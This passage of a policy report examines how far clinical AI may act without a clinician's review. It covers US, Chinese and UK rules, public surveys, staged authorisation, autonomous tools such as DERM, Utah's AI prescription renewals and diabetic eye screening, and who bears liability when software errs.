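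California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when they process requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime. Because the ban concerns decisions that go against the patient, it seems to still let insurers use software to speed up approvals.

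Texas's SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, is more permissive. Practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis and to recommend treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records that the AI creates. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and the highest applies only to people who exploit health information for financial gain. China's 2022 national rules for online consultations forbid software to replace the doctor and ban AI from generating prescriptions automatically. Software may assist, but the doctor who conducts the consultation must write the prescription.

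Only the Illinois law is mainly about the relationship between two people. The other three laws involve a clinician in decisions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as refusals or prescriptions. A legislator who came to trust the software might see less reason to keep a clinician involved in those decisions.

### What patients and the public told the Commission

The National Commission's call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. Of the 761 responses, 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, and the rest did not say which they were. Anyone could respond and every question was optional, so the results reflect the views of those interested enough to do so.

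The MHRA reports a "strong consensus" among respondents that AI should add to professionals' work and should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Patients expected a clinician to check any clinical decision that involved AI. Professionals warned of over-reliance, and industry respondents supported keeping a human in the loop. The MHRA could not give a percentage for this finding because none of the multiple-choice questions covered human involvement. The free-text question on liability included two scenarios, one in which a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI and one in which a professional wrongly follows a mistaken one. In both, a professional makes the final decision, so respondents had little prompting to think about AI that acts alone.

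Better evidence comes from research that gave people time to learn about the subject and argue. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, worked with the polling company Ipsos to run a series of workshops with members of the public in March and April 2026. Experts briefed the participants, who then discussed real uses of AI and different ways of regulating it. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* reports 78 participants, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, although the MHRA had earlier put the number at 75. No group met in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

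The foundation published the results in September 2026. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) conclude that participants largely supported AI in health care provided strong safeguards were in place, and that accuracy and human oversight were essential. According to Ipsos, accuracy mattered most, and participants generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be in a real-world setting with enough time. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly for diagnosis, and would accept lighter rules for administrative tasks as long as robust oversight remained. They valued speed for reducing waits, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

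This ranking is awkward for anyone who wants to reserve some judgements for humans however accurate the AI is. People who want oversight mainly to guard against mistakes should want less of it as mistakes become rarer. A group of fewer than eighty people is too small to show how common that reasoning is, but the foundation's larger surveys found some of the same pattern.

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people, conducted between July and October 2025, about six possible uses of AI in the NHS. The researchers told half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to check them. When staff would check, 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or course of treatment and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower in the other half, with the largest differences for diagnosis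 and treatment. Since each person saw only one version, the gap cannot come from respondents noticing the contrast and answering as they thought they should.

In the same survey, 70% of people thought it more important that a human checks an AI tool's outputs than that test results arrive as quickly as possible, while 30% chose speed. A smaller majority, 55% to 45%, thought it more important to always get health advice from a person than to get it as quickly as possible. The two questions differ in more than one way, but the answers suggest that the public cares more about having a person check the AI's outputs than about getting advice from a person.

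Beliefs about accuracy may explain part of this caution. Only 24% of the public agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, and 36% disagreed. Among 2,027 NHS staff, 50% agreed and 26% disagreed. Staff were also much more likely to support using AI for patient care (80%, against 54% of the public). The survey cannot show that beliefs about accuracy cause this difference in support. If they do, public resistance could soften as the evidence for AI improves.

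Some opposition to clinical AI would probably remain even if the technology improved. The MHRA describes an Ipsos survey of 2,214 UK adults in December 2025, in which many respondents said AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals. A consistent minority believed it would never be safe enough.

### Which reasons would survive more accurate AI

A survey by King's College London and its partners, which 2,093 UK adults took in March 2026 (King's College London, *Use of AI in healthcare*), comes closest to separating worry about errors from worry about losing human contact. Asked how they felt about AI in healthcare, 39% were anxious about whether it is safe and accurate, while 24% were concerned that it would make care feel less human, according to Responsible AI UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS* (2026). Women were much more likely than men to choose the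 first answer (46% against 31%) but only slightly more likely to choose the second (26% against 22%).

People's objections to particular uses of AI also suggest that they fear more than mistakes. In a regional study, NHS North East and North Cumbria found strong support for AI that assists professionals, including with diagnosis, but wide opposition to its use in mental health, end-of-life care and the care of children. If respondents had feared only mistakes, we would expect them to oppose its use in diagnosis too. Patients in the areas where they opposed AI often need comfort or somebody to speak up for them. But these patients are also vulnerable and mistakes in their care can be grave, so fear of mistakes may explain some of the opposition.

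The Commission asked National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, to consult people whom ordinary consultations tend to miss. Its three online workshops included 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system and a diagnostic tool. According to the MHRA's summary, all the groups wanted to be able to speak to a person. Carers stressed that AI misses emotional context and nuance, and people with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions. Participants cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about a technical explanation of the software.

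Some of these reasons would no longer hold if the software improved. The carers' complaint is partly about accuracy, because a patient's distress is a clinical fact, and later systems may miss fewer such facts. The demand for a higher standard of proof no longer applies once someone has met that standard.

Even the argument from the patient's values is weaker than it looks. If the choice about dialysis depends on what the patient wants, he should make it. The case for involving a doctor is that she can help him decide better than software could. This may be true of a doctor who has known him for years, but it is less obvious for a stranger with a ten-minute appointment. Researchers could test whether doctors help patients decide better than software does.

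The wish for human contact is different, because better software does not satisfy it. A man who wants another person to tell him he is dying does not get what he wants from a machine, however well the news is worded. But this is his preference, and he can give it up. It therefore supports a right to see a person on request, but not Illinois's rule, which also stops a willing adult from choosing a therapy service run by AI.

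The need for accountability also remains, because even a very accurate system will sometimes harm someone and a family will want an explanation. For most decisions, the doctor in charge of the service could explain how she had tested the system and why the service relied on it. That would not be enough for a person detained in hospital, who needs to challenge the reasons in their own case. So probably only a few judgements should stay with humans at any level of accuracy. These include compulsory treatment, detention, and decisions for which the patient asks for a person. The case for the other current restrictions depends on how good the software is, and legislatures should be ready to revisit them.

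### Waiting lists and people without care

Reserving therapy for human therapists does not increase the number of therapists, and many people already use AI in place of a clinician. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (Duffy, Clark and MacAskill, 2026) reports from the King's survey that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. One in ten had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional. Difficulty in reaching the NHS is one reason. *AI- CA Views* (Pennell, 2026) lists waits for GPs and delays in physiotherapy among the causes, based on public feedback that the patient watchdog Healthwatch reviewed during 2025.

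For people on a waiting list, the alternative to AI may be no care at all. If a legislature bans a purpose-built AI therapy service, they can still use a general chatbot, which may have had no clinical testing. The ban could then leave them worse off than a mediocre but supervised product would.

People who want to reserve some judgements for humans can answer that the public accepts some delay for the sake of safety. In the King's survey, 76% wanted AI tools for patient care to be officially approved and regulated even if this slowed their adoption. That is a good argument for testing products before the NHS uses them, but a product that passes a test can still work without a clinician involved in every case. The survey also did not specifically recruit people waiting for care, and someone who has waited months for a therapist might answer differently.

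A better reply is that AI could make care less fair. If it fills the gaps in public services, richer patients will pay to see a human and poorer ones will get the software. The people most likely to be left with the software are also the most sceptical of it. In the Health Foundation survey, 22% of those in casual work, in the lowest-grade jobs or dependent on benefits thought that AI would improve the quality of care, and 28% thought that it would make it worse. Carers in the National Voices workshops also warned of a two-tier system. But a ban would not remove the divide, because richer patients would still pay for a therapist and poorer ones would lose the software as well.

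The software can also do harm. King's Health Partners (2026) found that one in four 18-to-24-year-olds said using AI for health had been bad for their mental health, though even in this group more people reported good effects than bad ones. A legislator could reasonably cite these figures in support of testing and supervising such products, but they are weak evidence for banning them all.

If the law reserved for clinicians only the decisions that can leave a patient without care, it would remove much of the conflict between keeping judgements with humans and keeping waits short. California's law comes close to this by restricting refusals. The same rule would work for the potassium result. The man should be able to get software's advice to go to hospital today without waiting for the GP to finish her surgery, because he would lose only an afternoon if it were a false alarm. But a clinician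 should decide whether he can safely wait two weeks, since that decision may remove the last chance that anybody will look at his drugs. The software would still have to be accurate, because too many false alarms would take up beds and staff and lengthen other people's waits.

The equivalent in therapy would be to let a tested system support people on a waiting list, but not remove anyone from the list or decide that they do not need a therapist. Illinois allows therapists to use AI for notes and billing, which may free some time for clients, but forbids them to let AI support a client directly, even during weeks when no therapist is available.

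## The view that AI can take over defined tasks once it has proved safe

Supporters of open delegation want to treat software like a trainee doctor, who earns independence in steps. At first a consultant checks each of her decisions, later the consultant is nearby if she needs help, and eventually she works alone. She still makes mistakes, but her supervisors have seen enough of her work to believe that these are rare. In their view, a health service could let a system do one bounded task without a clinician reviewing each result if evidence from many cases shows that it does the task at least as safely as the clinicians who do it now.

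A GP who approves forty AI drafts without reading them is already delegating to the AI, but nobody has tested the software for use without review, decided which patients to exclude or accepted responsibility for the results. Under open delegation, somebody has to do all three before the software acts alone. Open delegation could also save clinicians time if their review of each case was adding little.

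For blood results, the software would start with a small task. It could tell patients that their potassium is normal if the figure is within the usual range, earlier results are steady and the record shows no drug that affects potassium. The GP would handle everything else, including any patient with a potassium of 6.1, regardless of how the software interpreted the sample.

Supporters still have to specify what the software's safety should be compared with. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American organisation that evaluates digital health products, would compare autonomous tools with the care that patients get today, because for many people the alternative is poor care or none. This is a lower standard than members of the British public set in the Health Foundation's workshops, where they expected AI to match a clinician who had enough time. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence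 and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) also recommends judging the tools by patients' outcomes instead of by whether staff followed a process. PHTI accepts that makers may start with lower-risk patients but wants them to move quickly to high-risk ones, who have the most to gain.

### Staged authorisation

The National Commission's proposal for staged authorisation applies part of this idea to products. The MHRA compares it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

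The maker of a new model would first find a suitable place to use it, such as a hospital trust that can demonstrate "AI readiness". The trust would use the model under close supervision, within tight limits and with extra risk controls, while it and the maker gathered evidence of how the model performs on real patients. If the evidence was good enough, the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation, and monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use. According to HTN, the Commission also wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use.

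The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March define readiness as having the systems, digital infrastructure, governance and skills to use AI safely. Commissioners discussed accrediting providers in tiers and giving the most ready earlier access to new systems. They insisted that early access should not reduce a manufacturer's duty to show that its product is safe and improves patients' outcomes. They also suggested a fast way to settle disputes so that long court cases would not interrupt access. The chair stressed that these ideas were for discussion and that nobody was actively developing them.

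Makers cannot use the pathway yet. The government accepted the recommendation in October, but *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports only that it will "explore" staged pathways. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers, regulators and healthcare organisations test products together. This phase will study how to monitor AI devices after they enter use, and any staged pathway would depend on such monitoring.

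A fully authorised AI product might still need a clinician's involvement, unlike a learner driver, who can drive alone after passing the test. For example, an AI scribe could pass every stage and still need a GP to sign each note. In its summary of the proposal, the MHRA promises wider use to products that perform well but does not say that any of them may act without a clinician. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians" and that the recommendations deliver this.

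The Commission came closer to endorsing independence when it discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026), a *Health Service Journal* article that draws on minutes the journal saw, quotes the commissioners' advice that deployment should "mirror that of human professional style progression", with agents showing capability over time before they take on riskier work. The commissioners welcomed a discussion paper's proposal to set the rules by how autonomous an agent is, but asked for work on what else should count. Autonomy alone would be a poor guide, since an agent that books appointments unsupervised is more autonomous but much less dangerous than one that suggests insulin doses to a nurse.

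The phrase "earned autonomy" also appears in the February minutes of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, but there it applies to companies rather than AI systems. Developers with a good record might face a shorter check before a product reaches the market. Members thought this would depend on how well a company monitored its products in use, and the chair again described the idea as theoretical.

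### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Another proposal is to let AI qualify in law as a practitioner entitled to prescribe drugs. The American congressman David Schweikert introduced a bill to do this, the Healthy Technology Act, in January 2025. The state concerned would have to authorise the AI, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices in the United States, would have to approve or clear it.

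Current law does not support this view. US state licensing rules are based on the assumption that licence holders will be human, as the law firm Quarles explains in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. The Medical Council of New Zealand's rule that a doctor's registration cannot pass to an AI system is based on the same assumption.

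A licensing body could do things that a single device approval does not, such as define the software's scope of practice, test it on cases its maker had never seen, require a supervised period, make it requalify every few years and hear complaints from patients. But a device regulator with enough powers could impose most of these as conditions of approval, and staged authorisation already includes the supervised period.

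Discipline is harder to copy because software has no registration or career to lose. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so it cannot be sued. It would make more sense to license the organisation that runs the software and require it to name a clinician who answers for the service. British regulators already do something similar. The pharmacy regulator registers pharmacies, and the General Optical Council, which regulates optometrists, oversees some optical businesses. The council's *GOC response to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that a review of its business standards will probably consider what businesses must do to procure safe AI.

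### Skin cancer referrals in the NHS

AI already acts without case-by-case review in parts of the NHS. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions after a GP has referred the patient for suspected cancer. In the process that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software gives a suspected diagnosis. If a lesion fits more than one diagnosis, DERM reports the most serious. Cases labelled cancer or pre-cancer go to a dermatologist. If the label is benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with the results and advice to seek help if the lesion changes.

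The NHS has a practical reason to want AI to take over defined tasks. GPs made over 650,000 urgent skin referrals in 2023/24, and about 120,000 of those patients did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. NHS England estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its committee first recommended only more research on DERM, but NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) conditionally recommends DERM for three years while the NHS gathers evidence on how well it works and what it costs. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and updated the plan for gathering evidence, but did not change the recommendation.

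NHS England advises trusts to get informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's images. It also says that a new site should consider having a clinician read each case as well, and can let DERM work alone "once there is local confidence". NHS England does not specify how many cases that takes or what error rate would be too high. A consultant signing off a trainee would normally have firmer criteria.

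For patients with black or brown skin, the second reading should continue throughout the three years. DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but it has assessed fewer of them. Skin Analytics therefore sends patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, this affects 2% to 4% of all patients, so the extra safety adds little work. This arrangement also shows how a service can let AI work independently for some patients before others.

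An NHS report covering more than 33,500 patients found that DERM had a negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who really are clear) of 99.8%, against 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face, according to Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*. If DERM had handled all 650,000 referrals and discharged 30% of them, it would have wrongly reassured about 390 people a year at an error rate of 0.2%. Dermatologists discharging the same number of people would have wrongly reassured about 2,100 at their error rate.

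That gap probably overstates DERM's advantage. Negative predictive value rises as a disease becomes rarer among the people tested. If 5% of patients had cancer, software that cleared everybody would still have a negative predictive value of 95%. The two figures are therefore comparable only if DERM and the dermatologists were clearing similar patients. NICE was more cautious, finding that DERM may be about as accurate as a dermatologist.

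NHS England's recommendations do not settle who compensates a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges, so that would depend on the ordinary rules on negligence and indemnity.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has attracted more attention than DERM, but so far the AI has had less independence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the country's first state-approved programme in which AI could legally take part in medical decisions on renewals. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story.

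The company Doctronic runs the service. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains how it is meant to work. The system checks the patient's identity and confirms that he is in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in his health and whether he takes the drug as prescribed. If it finds a problem, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, for $4.

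*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

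The pilot has three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. It was still in that phase in May 2026, when results from the first five months came out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. So if the AI had acted alone, roughly one in eleven of the renewals it approved would have gone against a physician's judgement. Some of those physicians may have been too cautious. In its earlier status report, the state said that Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review.

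The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in the later phases.

Accounts of the supervised period differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says that physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore says the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second is much stricter, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would test most of the drugs once or twice. Even 250 cases in one class prove less than they seem to. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the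 usual 95% level of confidence. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.)

Doctronic's earlier evidence came from urgent care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a company study in which the AI's diagnosis matched the clinicians' in four out of five urgent-care consultations and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, but they are weak evidence about prescription renewals, where the danger is often something that has changed since the first prescription.

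In the potassium case, suppose the man asks a service like this to renew his ramipril. When the chatbot asks what else he takes, he forgets the spironolactone that the hospital added, and he does not mention his potassium because nobody has told him the result. The renewal therefore looks routine. In May 2026 Utah considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against how little information prescribers often have when they renew drugs now. This comparison is fair if the aim is to match present care, but a record that showed the spironolactone and the blood result could prevent a mistake that present care also makes.

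Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted. The agreement was for 12 months from late 2025, according to Drug Topics (2026), so it is due to expire around the end of 2026 unless the state extends it. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI system. The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, but it does not establish who was at fault.

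### Diabetic eye screening in the United States

The longest-running example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the US FDA authorised in April 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save a patient's sight, but many people miss their regular eye examination.

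A member of staff in a family doctor's surgery photographs both eyes. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should be tested again in 12 months. The system is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. It is unsuitable for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

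In the main trial, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. The software detected 87% of the people with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. This miss rate may be tolerable in a screening programme because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be back in a year, but it would be alarming in a test for melanoma.

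The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. This is the clearest assignment of responsibility in the three schemes. Responsibility is also fairly easy to assign here, because the software does one thing and an expert can check later whether it read a photograph correctly.

### How far the comparison with a trainee holds

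Software can be tested much more thoroughly than any trainee. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one cancer per thousand patients it clears, a tester needs about 3,000 cleared cases without a miss, which is more than any consultant watches a trainee assess. A tester can also deliberately include rare cancers, whereas a trainee sees only the patients who happen to come to clinic. The tester can also run the same photographs through two versions of the software and compare the answers.

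Software is also more consistent in some ways. DERM uses a fixed algorithm, so it should give the same photograph the same label wherever and whenever it is used. But results may still differ between hospitals, because one may take worse photographs or refer different patients. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, warned in the MHRA's announcement that generative AI "can behave differently in different circumstances". The comparison with a trainee therefore works better for DERM and eye screening than for a chatbot that interprets whatever a patient types.

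A trainee brings general knowledge to a narrow task, so while examining the mole the GP asked about, she may notice a worse one beside it or that the patient has lost weight. DERM assesses only the lesion that somebody chose to photograph. Passing a test on that task does not show that it can do the rest of the examination, so the service has to decide who will do it.

Doctors have different blind spots, so a patient whom one doctor wrongly reassures may do better with the next. An AI system has the same blind spots wherever it is used, so a second opinion from another hospital with the same software is almost worthless. The system could make fewer errors than doctors overall, yet make all of them in patients with one unusual kind of cancer. However, its maker can correct a fault everywhere at once, whereas retraining a thousand doctors would take years.

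Test results for one version of an AI product may not hold for the next, because an update can change how the product behaves. A doctor's competence seldom changes so suddenly. Manufacturers can partly address this with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what they intend to modify, how they will control the change and how they will assess its effects, but the plan cannot cover effects that nobody foresaw. After any substantial update, a service should run the new version on old cases and have clinicians review its decisions for a while before letting it make decisions without review again.

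Someone also has to keep checking after the supervised period. Accurx, which sells an AI scribe, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that it reviews a random sample of notes every month, although clinicians still sign off every note. Sampling can catch common errors but is slow to find rare ones. At two misses per thousand cleared patients, a monthly sample of 100 of them would contain one missed cancer about every five months. For DERM, following up everyone it discharges and counting later cancer diagnoses would be better.

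The comparison with a trainee doctor is a good argument for supervising AI before trusting it, and for trusting it with a narrow task before a wide one. It is a poor guide to whether supervision should then be relaxed, because an independent doctor can recognise an unfamiliar case and is still the person her supervisors assessed, while an AI system may miss such a case and may be changed after its assessment.

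### Who answers, and what the referring doctor must do

With an autonomous system, no colleague answers for how the work is done, and each scheme fills that gap differently.

| Scheme | Who decides that the system is fit to use | Who takes the colleague's place | What is left for the patient's doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation (proposed) | The MHRA, using evidence from the maker and healthcare provider | The maker and provider, as their contract divides the work | Follow the agreed controls and report problems |
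| Licensed AI (proposed) | A licensing body | The licence holder, which would need to be a company to be answerable | Check that the task is within the licence |
| DERM | The device regulator, then the trust, with advice from NICE and NHS England | Most plausibly the trust that runs the service, with the maker answering for the product | Refer, and respond if the patient returns |
| Utah renewals | The state | In phase 1, the authorising practitioner; later, most plausibly Doctronic | Possibly nothing, since the patient can apply without her |
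| US eye screening | The FDA | The maker, for errors in reading the images | Choose suitable patients and act on the result |

In most of these schemes an organisation replaces the colleague. ai@cam objects that "accountability cannot be automated" and that someone must retain meaningful authority. An organisation can meet this objection if it names a person who can switch the system off and who sees the data needed to decide when to do so. A trust that cannot name such a person should not let the software discharge patients.

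The GMC has no specific rules for a doctor who refers a patient to an autonomous service, but its rules on referral fit better than its rules on delegation. A GP who sends a patient to a skin cancer clinic is asking the clinic to take over part of the patient's care. She did not choose DERM and may not know that the clinic uses it. The GMC's 2013 guidance told doctors who referred patients outside the regulated professions to satisfy themselves that systems were in place to assure safety, such as NHS commissioning. By that standard, a GP could reasonably rely on the NHS to have vetted DERM. It would be unfair to expect her to investigate the algorithm. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's view that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage.

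She would still be responsible for her own part, which is to examine the patient properly, say in the referral which lesion worries her and why, and tell him to come back if it changes. An American doctor who offers eye screening has a similar duty to exclude patients with symptoms and make sure those with a positive result see a specialist.

A GP's judgement matters most when she disagrees with the AI's result. NICE states that its guidance does not override a professional's responsibility to make decisions suited to the individual patient. The General Optical Council says that if it investigated a case involving AI, it would ask how far the professional had recognised a problem with the tool and what she then decided to do. So if DERM discharges a man but his GP still thinks his mole looks like melanoma, she should ask for a dermatologist to see him rather than refer him again by the same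 route, where the same software would probably give the same answer.

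## The view that doctors, employers and developers should share responsibility

Supporters of shared responsibility want doctors, employers and developers all to answer for what happens to the patient, because at present the doctor can be held responsible for decisions the other two made. Most clinical AI involves several parties. For example, a company builds a drafting tool, an employer installs it and a doctor approves what it writes. The maker of the American eye-screening software accepts liability for its errors, but this is simpler when no clinician interprets the result.

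### What a person can fairly answer for

The argument rests on the idea, usually traced to Aristotle, that it is fair to blame people only for what they could have known and controlled. In the earlier example, a GP approved a message telling a man with a potassium of 6.1 to book another test within a fortnight. If the software missed his spironolactone because it cannot read scanned letters, and the maker never told the practice, the GP could not have known about this fault. But she could have opened the clinic letter, so not knowing about the drug does not excuse her.

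How much the GP is to blame depends partly on her workload. Checking forty drafts at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. If the practice gave her 20, it had in effect decided that she would not read most of them properly, and it should answer for that. The maker should answer for keeping quiet about scanned letters. The GP should answer for approving a message she had not checked, when she could have left it in the queue or complained about the pace. The practice and the maker are still responsible despite her failure, which theirs only partly excuse.

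The same idea reduces developers' share of the blame, because a developer cannot control how many drafts a practice gives its doctors. This excuse is weaker if the developer sold the tool on the promise of clearing results in seconds.

The person who deserves discipline for the man's collapse is not necessarily the one who should pay compensation for it. The law already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from some defective products even if they took every care, partly because they can insure against the cost and spread it across their customers.

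### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but blaming them alone ignores how automation had left them out of practice.

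Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a person who bears the legal blame for a system's failures without having had control over them. Clinical AI usually turns the electronic record into a recommendation, which the clinician either accepts or replaces with her own decision. The paper's example is a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment.

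Companies have a commercial reason to keep a clinician signing off on decisions. Lawton and colleagues point out that a product sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one sold to make diagnoses. If a clinician signs off, the product faces lighter regulation and an injured patient has somebody other than the maker to sue.

The term "liability sink" is misleading about who pays, at least in the NHS. When an employed doctor is negligent at work, her employer is vicariously liable, which means it must compensate the patient. But a court must first find her at fault, so she still bears the blame. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in safety incidents can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Many recover partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it. The term better fits doctors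 in private practice, who arrange their own indemnity.

The paper's remedy is to redesign the software. For example, it could predict the outcome of each treatment and leave the clinician and patient to choose. This would help the man deciding whether to start dialysis more than it would help the GP. In the first version of the potassium case, the software gave her only information, and it still omitted the drug that mattered.

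### Medical Protection's case for changing the law

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors "could be held wholly liable" for following an AI suggestion that turns out to be wrong. In its invented case, which Pulse reproduces, a GP follows AI advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient has a haemorrhage and sues the GP. Medical Protection accepts that the GP remains responsible for prescribing, but thinks the company behind the flawed advice should be liable too.

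Dental Protection's edition for dentists, *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), has a more awkward example. A patient has tooth pain, and AI marks decay between two teeth on an X-ray. The dentist drills into one of them and finds no decay. The tooth later fractures, and a second dentist traces the pain to a different tooth. The first dentist could not see inside the tooth before drilling, although she might have looked harder for another cause of the pain.

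According to both editions, a clinician may face a negligence claim either for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice. Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products and make their suppliers strictly liable, meaning liable for a defect without proof of fault. It argues that this would give developers a stronger reason to design and test their products well. Medical Protection indemnifies doctors and would probably save money if developers paid more of the claims, though this does not make its argument wrong.

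Medical Protection welcomed the National Commission's recognition, in its September 2026 report, that clinicians risk becoming a liability sink. Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, called it disappointing that the report made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. The omission is easier to understand given that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had been reviewing that law since December 2025.

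### Following or rejecting the software's advice

Whether doctors really are in a difficult position depends on the law of negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, published a legal statement on harm from AI. The statement does not bind the courts. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), its general conclusion is that established principles of English law can deal with such harm without a special framework.

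The main principle, from the 1957 case *Bolam*, is that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Since a later case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects the test to remain central when doctors use AI. The firm says that a professional who does not understand a tool or does not properly oversee its output will struggle to show that she took reasonable care.

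If the GP follows the software and waits two weeks, few expert GPs would defend the delay in court, because the man had a potassium of 6.1 and was taking two drugs that raise it. The software's suggestion would help her little, because the clinic letter was in the record. If the software instead advises hospital, she overrules it, and the man collapses at home, she is not negligent merely because the software was right. The man would have to show that no responsible body of GPs would have kept him at home, or that the reasons for doing so made no sense.

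The dilemma is therefore less severe than Medical Protection suggests. A doctor has a defence for following or rejecting the software if she looked at the evidence and had reasons her colleagues would accept. She has no reasons to offer if she approved the draft without reading it.

The standard may change as the software improves. For example, the taskforce says a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours might be negligent if that choice cannot withstand logical analysis. Expert witnesses will probably disagree for some years about when a tool has become that good.

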